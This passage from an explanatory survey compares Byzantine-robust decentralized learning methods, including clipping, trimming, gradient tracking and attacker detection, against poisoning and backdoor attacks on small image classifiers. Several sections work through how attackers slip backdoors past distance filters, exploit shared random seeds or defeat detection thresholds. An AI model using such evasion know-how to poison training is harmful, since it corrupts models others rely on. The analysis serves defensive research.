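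In another network of two cliques, the two attackers had no connection to the link between the cliques. ClippedGossip was the only rule tested there that helped the cliques reach agreement when their data differed.

### An attack on the weakest cut

In the newest of the three comparisons, Gaucher and colleagues tested that weak cut more severely, using the two 13-node cliques from the comparison of guarantees. They gave each honest node between 1 and 11 Byzantine neighbours and trained a small neural network on handwritten digits for 300 rounds. Spectral heterogeneity disrupted ClippedGossip, geometric trimming and IOS more than dissensus and ALIE did, while CS+ was highly resilient.

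A simple calculation helps explain the gap between the two clipping rules. Suppose the nodes within each clique agree, so the only honest messages that move a node come from its eight neighbours in the other clique, all at distance D from it. The attackers push the node in the opposite direction.

- The version of ClippedGossip in this test computes its radius from the nearest neighbours and divides by b. With b attackers, that gives D√(8/b).
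- Under geometric trimming, each attacker can offset two honest neighbours, as in the earlier calculation for this network.
- Under CS+, the radius is D for up to four attackers, so each can offset only one honest neighbour.

| Byzantine neighbours | Honest neighbours offset, ClippedGossip | Geometric trimming | CS+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 5.7 | 8 | 4 |

With four attackers, ClippedGossip keeps less than a third of the pull between the cliques, and CS+ keeps half. CS+ does better because its radius is smaller, so anyone reporting a result for "clipping" has to state how the nodes set the radius. Even CS+ can stall here with five attackers, as calculated earlier.

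IOS did well in Wu and colleagues' tests but worse here, even though Gaucher and colleagues added momentum, which usually strengthens a defence. The most plausible reason is the difference in attacks. A sign-flipping attacker sends the same kind of message whether or not the rule will discard it, whereas the attackers here searched for the attack strength that did the most harm to the rule they faced.

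Each training experiment used only one random seed, which limits what can be concluded from the test, although the separate averaging tests used six. The main comparison of attacks is also limited because it reports training loss, not accuracy. In a further experiment on colour photographs, Gaucher and colleagues note that changes in training loss under the spectral heterogeneity and dissensus attacks did not always affect test accuracy, so an attack can look more damaging on one measure than on the other.

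### Backdoors leave ordinary accuracy intact

All these attacks are meant to make the model worse. A backdoor attacker instead wants the model to stay accurate except on inputs that carry a chosen mark, so a test that measures only ordinary accuracy and disagreement can't detect the backdoor.

The softmax classifier shows why distance is a poor guide here. It scores each digit by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding the results. Suppose the mark is four white pixels (value 1) in a corner that is black (value 0) in every ordinary image. The weights on those pixels then have no effect on ordinary images. If an attacker raises the four weights for the digit 7 by 1.5 each, the model moves a distance of only 3. Accuracy on ordinary images stays the same, but the score for 7 on a marked image rises by 6, which multiplies the odds of 7 against any other digit by about 400.

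Clipping slows this change but doesn't stop it. If every honest node gives an attacker weight 0.1 and the clipping radius is 0.3, the attackers can move all the models by 0.03 per round, or by 3 in 100 rounds. Honest gradients on the four weights are zero, so ordinary training doesn't reverse the drift. A filter that measures distance accepts the message if the shift is small compared with the honest spread. A loss test such as UBAR's also misses the shift, because the shift doesn't change the loss on clean images.

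The convergence guarantees don't rule out a backdoor either, because they bound only the gradient of the honest nodes' average loss, which is computed without any marked images.

In *BackDFL*, Bouchiha, Blanc and Han (2026) tested thirteen defences against backdoors. Five were designed for decentralized learning, including self-centred clipping, UBAR and BALANCE. The other eight were taken from training with a server, among them the trimmed mean and multi-Krum, a version of Krum that keeps several models. The default network had 20 nodes with ten neighbours each. Three nodes, or 15%, were malicious and poisoned a quarter of their training data. Some attackers used a fixed mark, while others optimized the mark or adjusted their updates to make the backdoor last.

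The defences failed when as few as 15% of nodes were malicious, especially when data differed between nodes, and their robustness varied considerably with the network's shape. According to Bouchiha and colleagues, earlier studies overestimated robustness because they used fixed marks and attackers that did not adapt. Gabrielli and Tolomei's earlier tests of BALANCE suggested that the placement of the attackers was another reason.

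With a central server, the same kind of attack separated the defences more clearly. Multi-Krum and two other methods held the backdoor's success rate to about 16–21%. Simple norm clipping and two others let it rise as high as 84%, and the backdoor lasted under those three. Ordinary accuracy didn't reveal this difference, because it stayed at 94% or higher under every defence. The norm clipping results fit the example above, since limiting the length of an update does little against a change that doesn't need to be long.

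A server has an advantage partly because it receives every update. A node with ten neighbours receives only a sample, which can contain more than its share of attackers. In a randomly linked network of 17 honest nodes and three attackers, an honest node with ten neighbours has about a 12% chance of being linked to all three attackers. On average, about two honest nodes will therefore have 30% malicious neighbours, although only 15% of the network is malicious, and those nodes can then pass the backdoor on.

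Bouchiha and colleagues therefore report the attack's highest success rate at any honest node as well as an average. In their default setting, they also stop the attack partway through training and count how many rounds the backdoor lasts. Both measures belong in any test where a targeted error would matter.

### From small image models to larger ones

Nearly all this evidence comes from small image classifiers. Wu and colleagues' model has about 7,850 parameters, and the largest model in the backdoor benchmark, ResNet18, has about 11 million. None of these tests involved training a language model, and modern language models have billions of parameters or more.

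Some of the mechanisms don't depend on model size. A filter that discards the only message from another clique loses that information in a model of any size. The relative distance of an ALIE message, z, doesn't depend on the number of parameters. An attacker that cancels two honest neighbours under trimming does so whatever the models contain. These tests are good evidence that such failures are possible, and if a rule fails on handwritten digits, there is reason to doubt it on other tasks.

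A good score on a simple classifier transfers less well to larger neural networks. Wu and colleagues' regularized classifier has a single best solution, so honest nodes training it can't settle on different good ones. Nodes training larger networks can, as two cliques did in He and colleagues' attack-free test on colour photographs. Clipping radii don't transfer, because typical distances between models change with the number of parameters, the learning rate and the momentum.

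Backdoors may also be harder to detect in larger models. If random gradient noise is equally strong in every parameter, it separates honest models by a distance that grows with the square root of the number of parameters. Going from 7,850 to 11 million parameters makes that distance about 37 times as large, so a harmful change of fixed length becomes much harder to detect. The change a backdoor needs could also grow with model size, and these experiments don't measure how the two compare.

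The exact rankings of the defences are the weakest part of the evidence because they change even between small networks trained on the same digits, depending on the radius and the attack. Before relying on a defence for a larger model, a user would have to repeat the comparison with that model, the real data split and attacks tuned to the chosen settings.

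## Combining the two defences, or removing attackers

In tests, filters tend to do worst against messages that look honest, and projections against steady pushes in one direction. An algorithm can cover both weaknesses by using two kinds of protection together, or by finding the attackers and removing them from training.

### Removing the farthest messages, then clipping the rest

Yang and Ghaderi (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via Remove-then-Clip Aggregation*, use a filter followed by a projection. Each node needs an upper bound on δmax and does the following:

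1. It removes the neighbours whose models are farthest from its own, starting with the farthest, as long as their total weight is at most δmax.
2. It clips the remaining differences to the radius τ = √(A/δmax), where A is the weighted sum of squared distances to the remaining neighbours.
3. It averages the results and gives the removed weight to its own model.

The radius resembles the oracle radius of He and colleagues, but the sum covers the neighbours that remain after step 1 instead of the honest ones. A node can therefore compute it. But the formula averages over gradient noise, so in practice the node has to use the distances it measures.

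The clipping step often does nothing. Suppose all neighbours have equal weight. If δmax allows for one attacker, τ² is the sum of the remaining squared distances, so no remaining difference can exceed τ. The rule is then the same as the geometric trimming that Gaucher and colleagues analysed. If δmax allows for four attackers, the node shortens a message only if its squared distance exceeds a quarter of the remaining total.

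In the example where B holds 3 and its honest neighbours hold 0, 4 and 9, B would reach 3.8 without an attacker. If Z sends 3,988, B removes that message and still reaches 3.8. If Z sends 8, B removes the honest 9 and moves to 3.6. Z does the most damage by sending a value slightly less than 6 below B's own, which brings B down to 1.4.

Yang and Ghaderi prove that the expected squared error is at most 10δmax times the largest expected squared distance to an honest neighbour. For B, this bound is 72, while the actual squared error never exceeds 5.76. The later bound for geometric trimming uses the weighted sum of squared distances instead of the largest one and gives 7.4.

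For training, they prove an error floor of order δmax ζ²/γ², provided that δmax is at most of order γ². He and colleagues had already proved a floor of the same order with the oracle radius, but the new rule doesn't require knowing who is honest.

### Where the gains of 3% to 35% come from

Yang and Ghaderi tested the rule on random networks of 30 nodes, with a 50% chance of a link between each pair. They sorted the handwritten digits by label before dividing them among the nodes, so each node received only a few kinds of digit. The table shows the gains in accuracy, apparently in percentage points, over ClippedGossip (the first number in each cell) and the geometric median (the second).

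| Model and attackers | Inner-product manipulation | ALIE | Dissensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 5 attackers | 10 and 14 | 6 and 3 | 9 and 6 |
| Six-layer network, 5 attackers | 10 and 10 | 5 and 7 | 13 and 14 |
| Six-layer network, 10 attackers | 26 and 22 | 4 and 7 | 35 and 26 |

UBAR did worst throughout. The gains were largest with ten attackers, when a third of the nodes were Byzantine. The gains under ALIE were smaller, perhaps because the attack was mild (its formula gives z = 0.15 with five attackers and 0.52 with ten).

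The test covers less than the three columns suggest. The version of inner-product manipulation used here pushes each node directly away from its honest neighbours, as dissensus does, so the two attacks differ only in the length of the message. Both also used a fixed strength, which matters because geometric trimming did worse than CS+ when Gaucher and colleagues let attackers tune theirs. Remove-then-clip probably shares that weakness because it rarely clips.

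The comparison also leaves out IOS and removal without clipping, so it doesn't show whether the combination is better than a good filter alone.

### Tracking the average gradient

Dezhboro and colleagues combine projection with randomly dropping suspicious links. Their method, GT-PD (gradient tracking with probabilistic edge dropout), changes the training algorithm as well as the averaging step.

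In ordinary decentralized SGD, each node follows its own gradient. If nodes have different data, these gradients are not zero at the best common model, so they keep pulling the nodes apart. In gradient tracking, each node also maintains a tracker yᵢ, which estimates the average gradient of the whole network. Nodes exchange both vectors and update them as follows:

xᵢ ← Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ − ηyᵢ

yᵢ ← Σⱼ wᵢⱼyⱼ + (new gᵢ − old gᵢ)

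Each node's tracker starts at that node's gradient. Doubly stochastic averaging leaves the trackers' mean unchanged, and each node then adds the change in its gradient to its tracker. The mean of the trackers therefore always equals the mean of the current gradients.

For the two honest nodes with losses x² and (x − 10)², a link of weight 0.25 and a learning rate of 0.1, plain averaging left the nodes at about 4.2 and 5.8. Gradient tracking brings both to 5, the best common value.

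But a tracker cannot correct an error. If a Byzantine message shifts the trackers' mean, the shift remains, because later rounds add only changes in the honest gradients. Suppose each of the two nodes gives an attacker weight 0.1 and clips to a radius of 1.5. The attackers can then shift the trackers' mean by 0.15 per round, or 15 in 100 rounds. By then the models are about 7 away from 5, and they keep moving.

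### The leaky integrator

GT-PD-L, the leaky variant, makes each tracker gradually forget its past. With a leak ℓ between 0 and 1, the tracker update becomes

yᵢ ← (1 − ℓ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼyⱼ + new gᵢ − (1 − ℓ) · old gᵢ.

An existing error is now multiplied by 1 − ℓ in every round. Since attackers can add at most δmax·τ per round, the error in the trackers' mean never exceeds (1 − ℓ)δmax·τ/ℓ. In the example with ℓ = 0.1, this bound is 1.35, which moves the models by at most about 0.7. Attackers can also push the models directly, which moves them by at most another 0.75, with or without the leak.

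The leak also discards honest information. With ℓ = 1, each tracker is the node's own current gradient, and the method becomes ordinary decentralized SGD. Intermediate values bring back part of the error that tracking is meant to remove. With ℓ = 0.1 and no attackers or clipping, the two nodes settle at about 4.7 and 5.3. A larger leak limits attackers more but makes the result more sensitive to differences between the nodes' data.

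### Dropping links at random

GT-PD gives each link a suspicion score S, which is the sum of one term for the models and one for the trackers, both from the previous round. Each term is the squared distance between the two nodes' vectors divided by the average of their squared lengths. Ignoring a small constant that prevents division by zero, a term is 0 for identical vectors, 2 for perpendicular ones and 4 for exact opposites of equal length, so S is between 0 and 8.

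If S is at most a tolerance S₀, the nodes keep the link. Otherwise, they keep it for that round with probability exp(−λ(S − S₀)), where λ sets how strongly they react. The main experiments reportedly use λ = 1 and S₀ = 3. With these values, the nodes keep a link with a score of 5 in 14% of rounds and one with the maximum score in 0.7%.

Scoring both the model and the tracker stops an attacker from sending a harmful model while copying an honest tracker. But Dezhboro and colleagues acknowledge that no distance-based score can isolate an attacker that stays close to honest nodes in both. In that case, projection and the leak have to limit the damage.

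### What balanced weights require

Dezhboro and colleagues argue that filters break double stochasticity, while their method preserves it. Their proof is correct, but it requires any two linked honest nodes to give each other equal weights and to drop the link in the same rounds. The nodes can do this because both compute the same score and use the same random draw, generated from a shared seed.

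A node doesn't know which neighbours are honest, so it has to share a seed with the Byzantine ones too. An attacker that knows the seed could work out the random draws in advance and send its most harmful messages when the link is likely to survive. The convergence proof rules this out by assuming that attackers can't foresee the draws. Drawing a new random number after each exchange of models would prevent the attack but require more communication.

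With a shared radius, clipping honest messages slows agreement but doesn't disturb the honest mean. The main convergence theorems still assume that honest messages are not clipped. For this to hold with a given probability, the radius has to grow with the square root of the number of rounds. A larger radius also lets more of each Byzantine message through, so the proof has to limit the Byzantine weight.

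That limit is very strict. For 16 honest nodes, ℓ = 0.1 and 30 rounds, δmax must be below about 0.0001 to ensure with 90% probability that no honest message is clipped. But in a network where every node has four neighbours, a single Byzantine neighbour has a Metropolis–Hastings weight of 0.2. The theorems also require a strongly convex (bowl-shaped) average loss, which rules out most neural networks.

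### A lead of 4.3 points over trimmed mean

Dezhboro and colleagues trained a softmax classifier on handwritten digits with 20 nodes, four of them Byzantine. Each node had four neighbours and its own mix of digits. They acknowledge that the settings exceed the limits in their theory. The accuracies were:

| Attack | Trimmed mean | GT-PD | GT-PD-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-flipping | 82.6% | 86.5% | 86.9% |
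| ALIE | 84.0% | 5.9% | 88.3% |
| Inner-product manipulation | 84.6% | 84.2% | 86.7% |

GT-PD-L led the trimmed mean by 4.3 points under the first two attacks and by 2.1 under the third. GT-PD's collapse under ALIE shows how damaging accumulated tracker errors can be. With four attackers among 20 nodes, ALIE shifts each message by only about 0.16 standard deviations, but does so every round.

Random dropping did not usefully distinguish attackers from honest neighbours under ALIE, since nodes kept 33% of their links to attackers and only 21% of their links to honest neighbours. The result must therefore come from projection and the leak. A run without dropping would have tested this directly. The comparison also lacks ClippedGossip and IOS.

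Dropping worked much better under sign-flipping, where nodes kept 2.6% of their links to attackers and 13% of their honest links. But the honest nodes then had little contact with one another. A node with three honest neighbours would receive nothing from them in about two thirds of rounds.

These percentages don't match the stated settings. Under inner-product manipulation, nodes kept less than 0.4% of their links to attackers, but λ = 1 and S₀ = 3 give every link at least a 0.7% chance of survival. The figures would be possible with S₀ = 0. The tolerance that produced the accuracies is therefore unclear, and anyone using the method should test several values.

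### Identifying attackers by their data

Remove-then-clip and GT-PD-L both leave attackers in the network. *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proposes DRSGD-ByMI, a three-phase method meant to identify attackers once and remove them for the rest of training.

The first is a warm-up, in which the nodes train with an existing robust rule such as UBAR, IOS or BALANCE until the honest models are close together. Each node sets aside part of its data for the second phase, detection, which works as follows:

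1. Each node splits the reserved data into two halves, computes a gradient on each half and sends both gradients to its neighbours.
2. The receiving node uses the neighbours' first gradients to compute a robust centre, such as their median.
3. It measures how far each neighbour's two gradients deviate from that centre and multiplies the two deviations together as an inner product. The result is the neighbour's score.

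An honest neighbour's two deviations come mostly from independent sampling noise, so its score is about as likely to be negative as positive. If a neighbour's data come from a different distribution, both deviations point in the same direction and the score is large and positive.

Negative scores show how large a score can become by chance. The node looks for the lowest threshold r at which the number of scores at or below −r is no more than a set fraction of the number at or above r. It then flags the neighbours above the threshold. Suppose the fraction is 20% and a node has 15 neighbours with these scores:

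- **Attackers:** 25, 28, 30, 35 and 40
- **Honest neighbours:** −7, −5, −3, −2, −0.5, 0.5, 1, 3, 4 and 6

When r is just above 5, only one negative score (−7) counts, against six positive scores. The ratio is 17%, so the node flags all five attackers and the honest neighbour whose score is 6. At r = 5, −5 also counts, and the ratio rises to 33%.

The target limits the false-discovery proportion, the share of flagged neighbours that are honest. Zhang and colleagues prove that this share stays close to the target if a node has enough Byzantine neighbours and its neighbours have enough reserved data. Otherwise, they bound the number of honest neighbours wrongly flagged by 2(ln m)³ in a network of m nodes. For the 150 nodes in their experiments, this bound is 252, which is more than the number of nodes and so provides no guarantee. Even without an attack, a node flags at least one honest neighbour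 whenever the score farthest from zero is positive, which happens about half the time.

### Training on the links that remain

Each node ignores messages from the neighbours it has flagged and rescales its remaining weights to sum to one. A node may reject a neighbour that still accepts its messages, so links can become one-way. The columns of the mixing matrix then generally don't sum to one, so some nodes' data would have too much influence.

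Rescaled SGD corrects this. Each node keeps a list with one number per node in the network and averages it with its neighbours' lists. The node's own entry converges to its long-run influence, and the node divides its gradient by that entry. In the earlier example, A, B and C settled at 3 because B's data counted too much. Rescaling brings them to the correct value of 7/3.

If every honest node has flagged all its attackers and the honest nodes can still reach one another, the average squared gradient over K iterations is of order

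1/√(m_g K),

where m_g is the number of honest machines. The error therefore has no floor, which Zhang and colleagues call exact convergence. Four times as many iterations halve the bound, as do four times as many honest machines. Decentralized SGD without attackers has the same rate.

The honest nodes must also stay connected after the mistaken removals. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is likely for random networks, but with a 50% chance of a link between any two nodes, their conditions hold only for networks of about 5,000 nodes or more.

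### Why the error can vanish

Error floors arise because a Byzantine node can pass for an honest node with unusual data. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that all honest nodes draw their data from the same distribution, so they can treat unusual data as a sign of an attacker. Where that assumption fails, an honest hospital with unusual patients would produce consistently different gradients, and its neighbours would probably flag it as an attacker.

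This assumption also makes the older error floors small, because heterogeneity then comes only from sampling. It is bounded by 4σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of the gradient on one sample and N is the number of samples at a node. With 400 samples per node, the bound is 1% of σ², and a floor of order δmax ζ²/γ² may be negligible in a well-connected network.

The method's theory also assumes that a Byzantine node differs from an honest one only because its samples come from another distribution, but a node that can send anything doesn't have to behave this way. Suppose the attacker with a score of 25 sends two gradients that deviate in opposite directions, which gives it a score of −50. For thresholds between 7 and 28, there is now one negative score for four positive ones, or 25%. The ratio is higher at every other threshold up to 50. None of these thresholds meets the 20% target, so the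 node flags nobody and misses all five attackers.

### High accuracy unless an attacker is missed

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 150 nodes. Each node was linked to about half of the others, and all had the same mix of images. They trained LeNet, a small neural network, for 500 iterations. The table compares each warm-up rule used throughout with the same rule followed by detection and removal. The test images were handwritten digits, and 20% of nodes were Byzantine.

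| Rule | Corrupted images | Corrupted gradients | Inner-product manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBAR | 93.3% → 97.2% | 93.3% → 97.4% | 93.0% → 97.6% |
| IOS | 95.2% → 97.4% | 76.3% → 96.9% | 10.9% → 97.4% |
| BALANCE | 86.5% → 97.1% | 97.3% → 97.3% | 97.2% → 97.3% |

Removing attackers brought every rule to about 97%, although BALANCE was already close to that under two of the attacks. Zhang and colleagues say IOS and UBAR performed poorly because they need an exact estimate of the number of Byzantine neighbours.

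The false-discovery proportion exceeded the 20% target in 16 of 54 combinations of data set, attack, rule and share of attackers, with a maximum of 42.8%. This did little harm because the network was dense. With 15 Byzantine and 60 honest neighbours, a proportion of 40% means a node loses 10 honest neighbours and keeps 50.

Missing an attacker did far more damage. When 10% of nodes used inner-product manipulation, 99.9% of honest nodes found all their Byzantine neighbours after an IOS warm-up, but average accuracy was only 78.8%. Across five runs with 135 honest nodes each, 99.9% corresponds to one node missing an attacker in one run. The average accuracy is also consistent with training collapsing completely in one run and reaching about 97% accuracy in the other four.

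A missed attacker does so much harm because the final phase uses plain weighted averaging, with no filter or projection. The attacker can also corrupt the lists used for rescaling. If a node's own entry in its list gets close to zero, the node's gradient steps become enormous.

### What each method gives up

| | Honest messages lost | Extra communication | Assumptions on data and loss |
|---|---|---|---|
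| Remove-then-clip | Up to weight δmax at each node in every round | None | Bounded differences between honest gradients |
| GT-PD-L | 79–87% of honest links per round in two tests | A tracker as large as the model, and shared random draws | Average loss with a single minimum |
| DRSGD-ByMI | Every wrongly flagged link, permanently | Two gradients once, then a list of one number per node each round | Honest data from one distribution |

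The losses in the first column matter most in sparse networks. When two cliques are joined by one link, remove-then-clip, like other filters, can discard the only message from the other side in every round. GT-PD-L may still keep that link occasionally, because the link has some chance of surviving whatever its score. If DRSGD-ByMI wrongly flags the link, it removes the connection permanently.

The methods also respond differently to an attacker that behaves well at first. Remove-then-clip evaluates each message without regard to the sender's past behaviour. GT-PD-L uses scores from the previous round, so an attacker could send honest-looking vectors in odd rounds and harmful ones in even rounds. Only the harmless messages would then risk being dropped. The harmful ones would usually get through, although projection would still limit each to the radius τ.

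DRSGD-ByMI is the most vulnerable, because an attacker needs to behave well only until the single detection phase ends. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether repeated detection would solve this. Each repetition could remove more honest links. It would also need new data, because the scores rely on samples that have not influenced the current models, and the nodes train on all their data after the first detection.

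*Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* (Vaishnav, Rangwala and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for mobile devices that checks neighbours in every round. Nodes sign statements about their links and pass on statements from others as evidence. Each node also runs the models it receives on its own data, then uses only neighbours that pass tests of trustworthiness, compatibility and model size. This takes extra messages and computation, and strict screening can split the network into groups with similar data. Such a split may be acceptable for this method, which trains a personalized model for each device, but it would defeat the purpose of training one shared model.

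Even continuous checks may not catch an attacker that alternates between true and false statements. Vaishnav and colleagues argue that the uncertainty about such a node stays high, which keeps its trust score low. In their formula, however, uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates, even if the evidence is inconsistent. If old evidence keeps its full weight, uncertainty falls to 0.05 after 100 statements, half of them false. The attacker's reputation then stays near one half, so whether it is excluded depends on where the user sets the trust threshold. Vaishnav and colleagues didn't test this case, because the attackers in their experiments lied about their links in every round.
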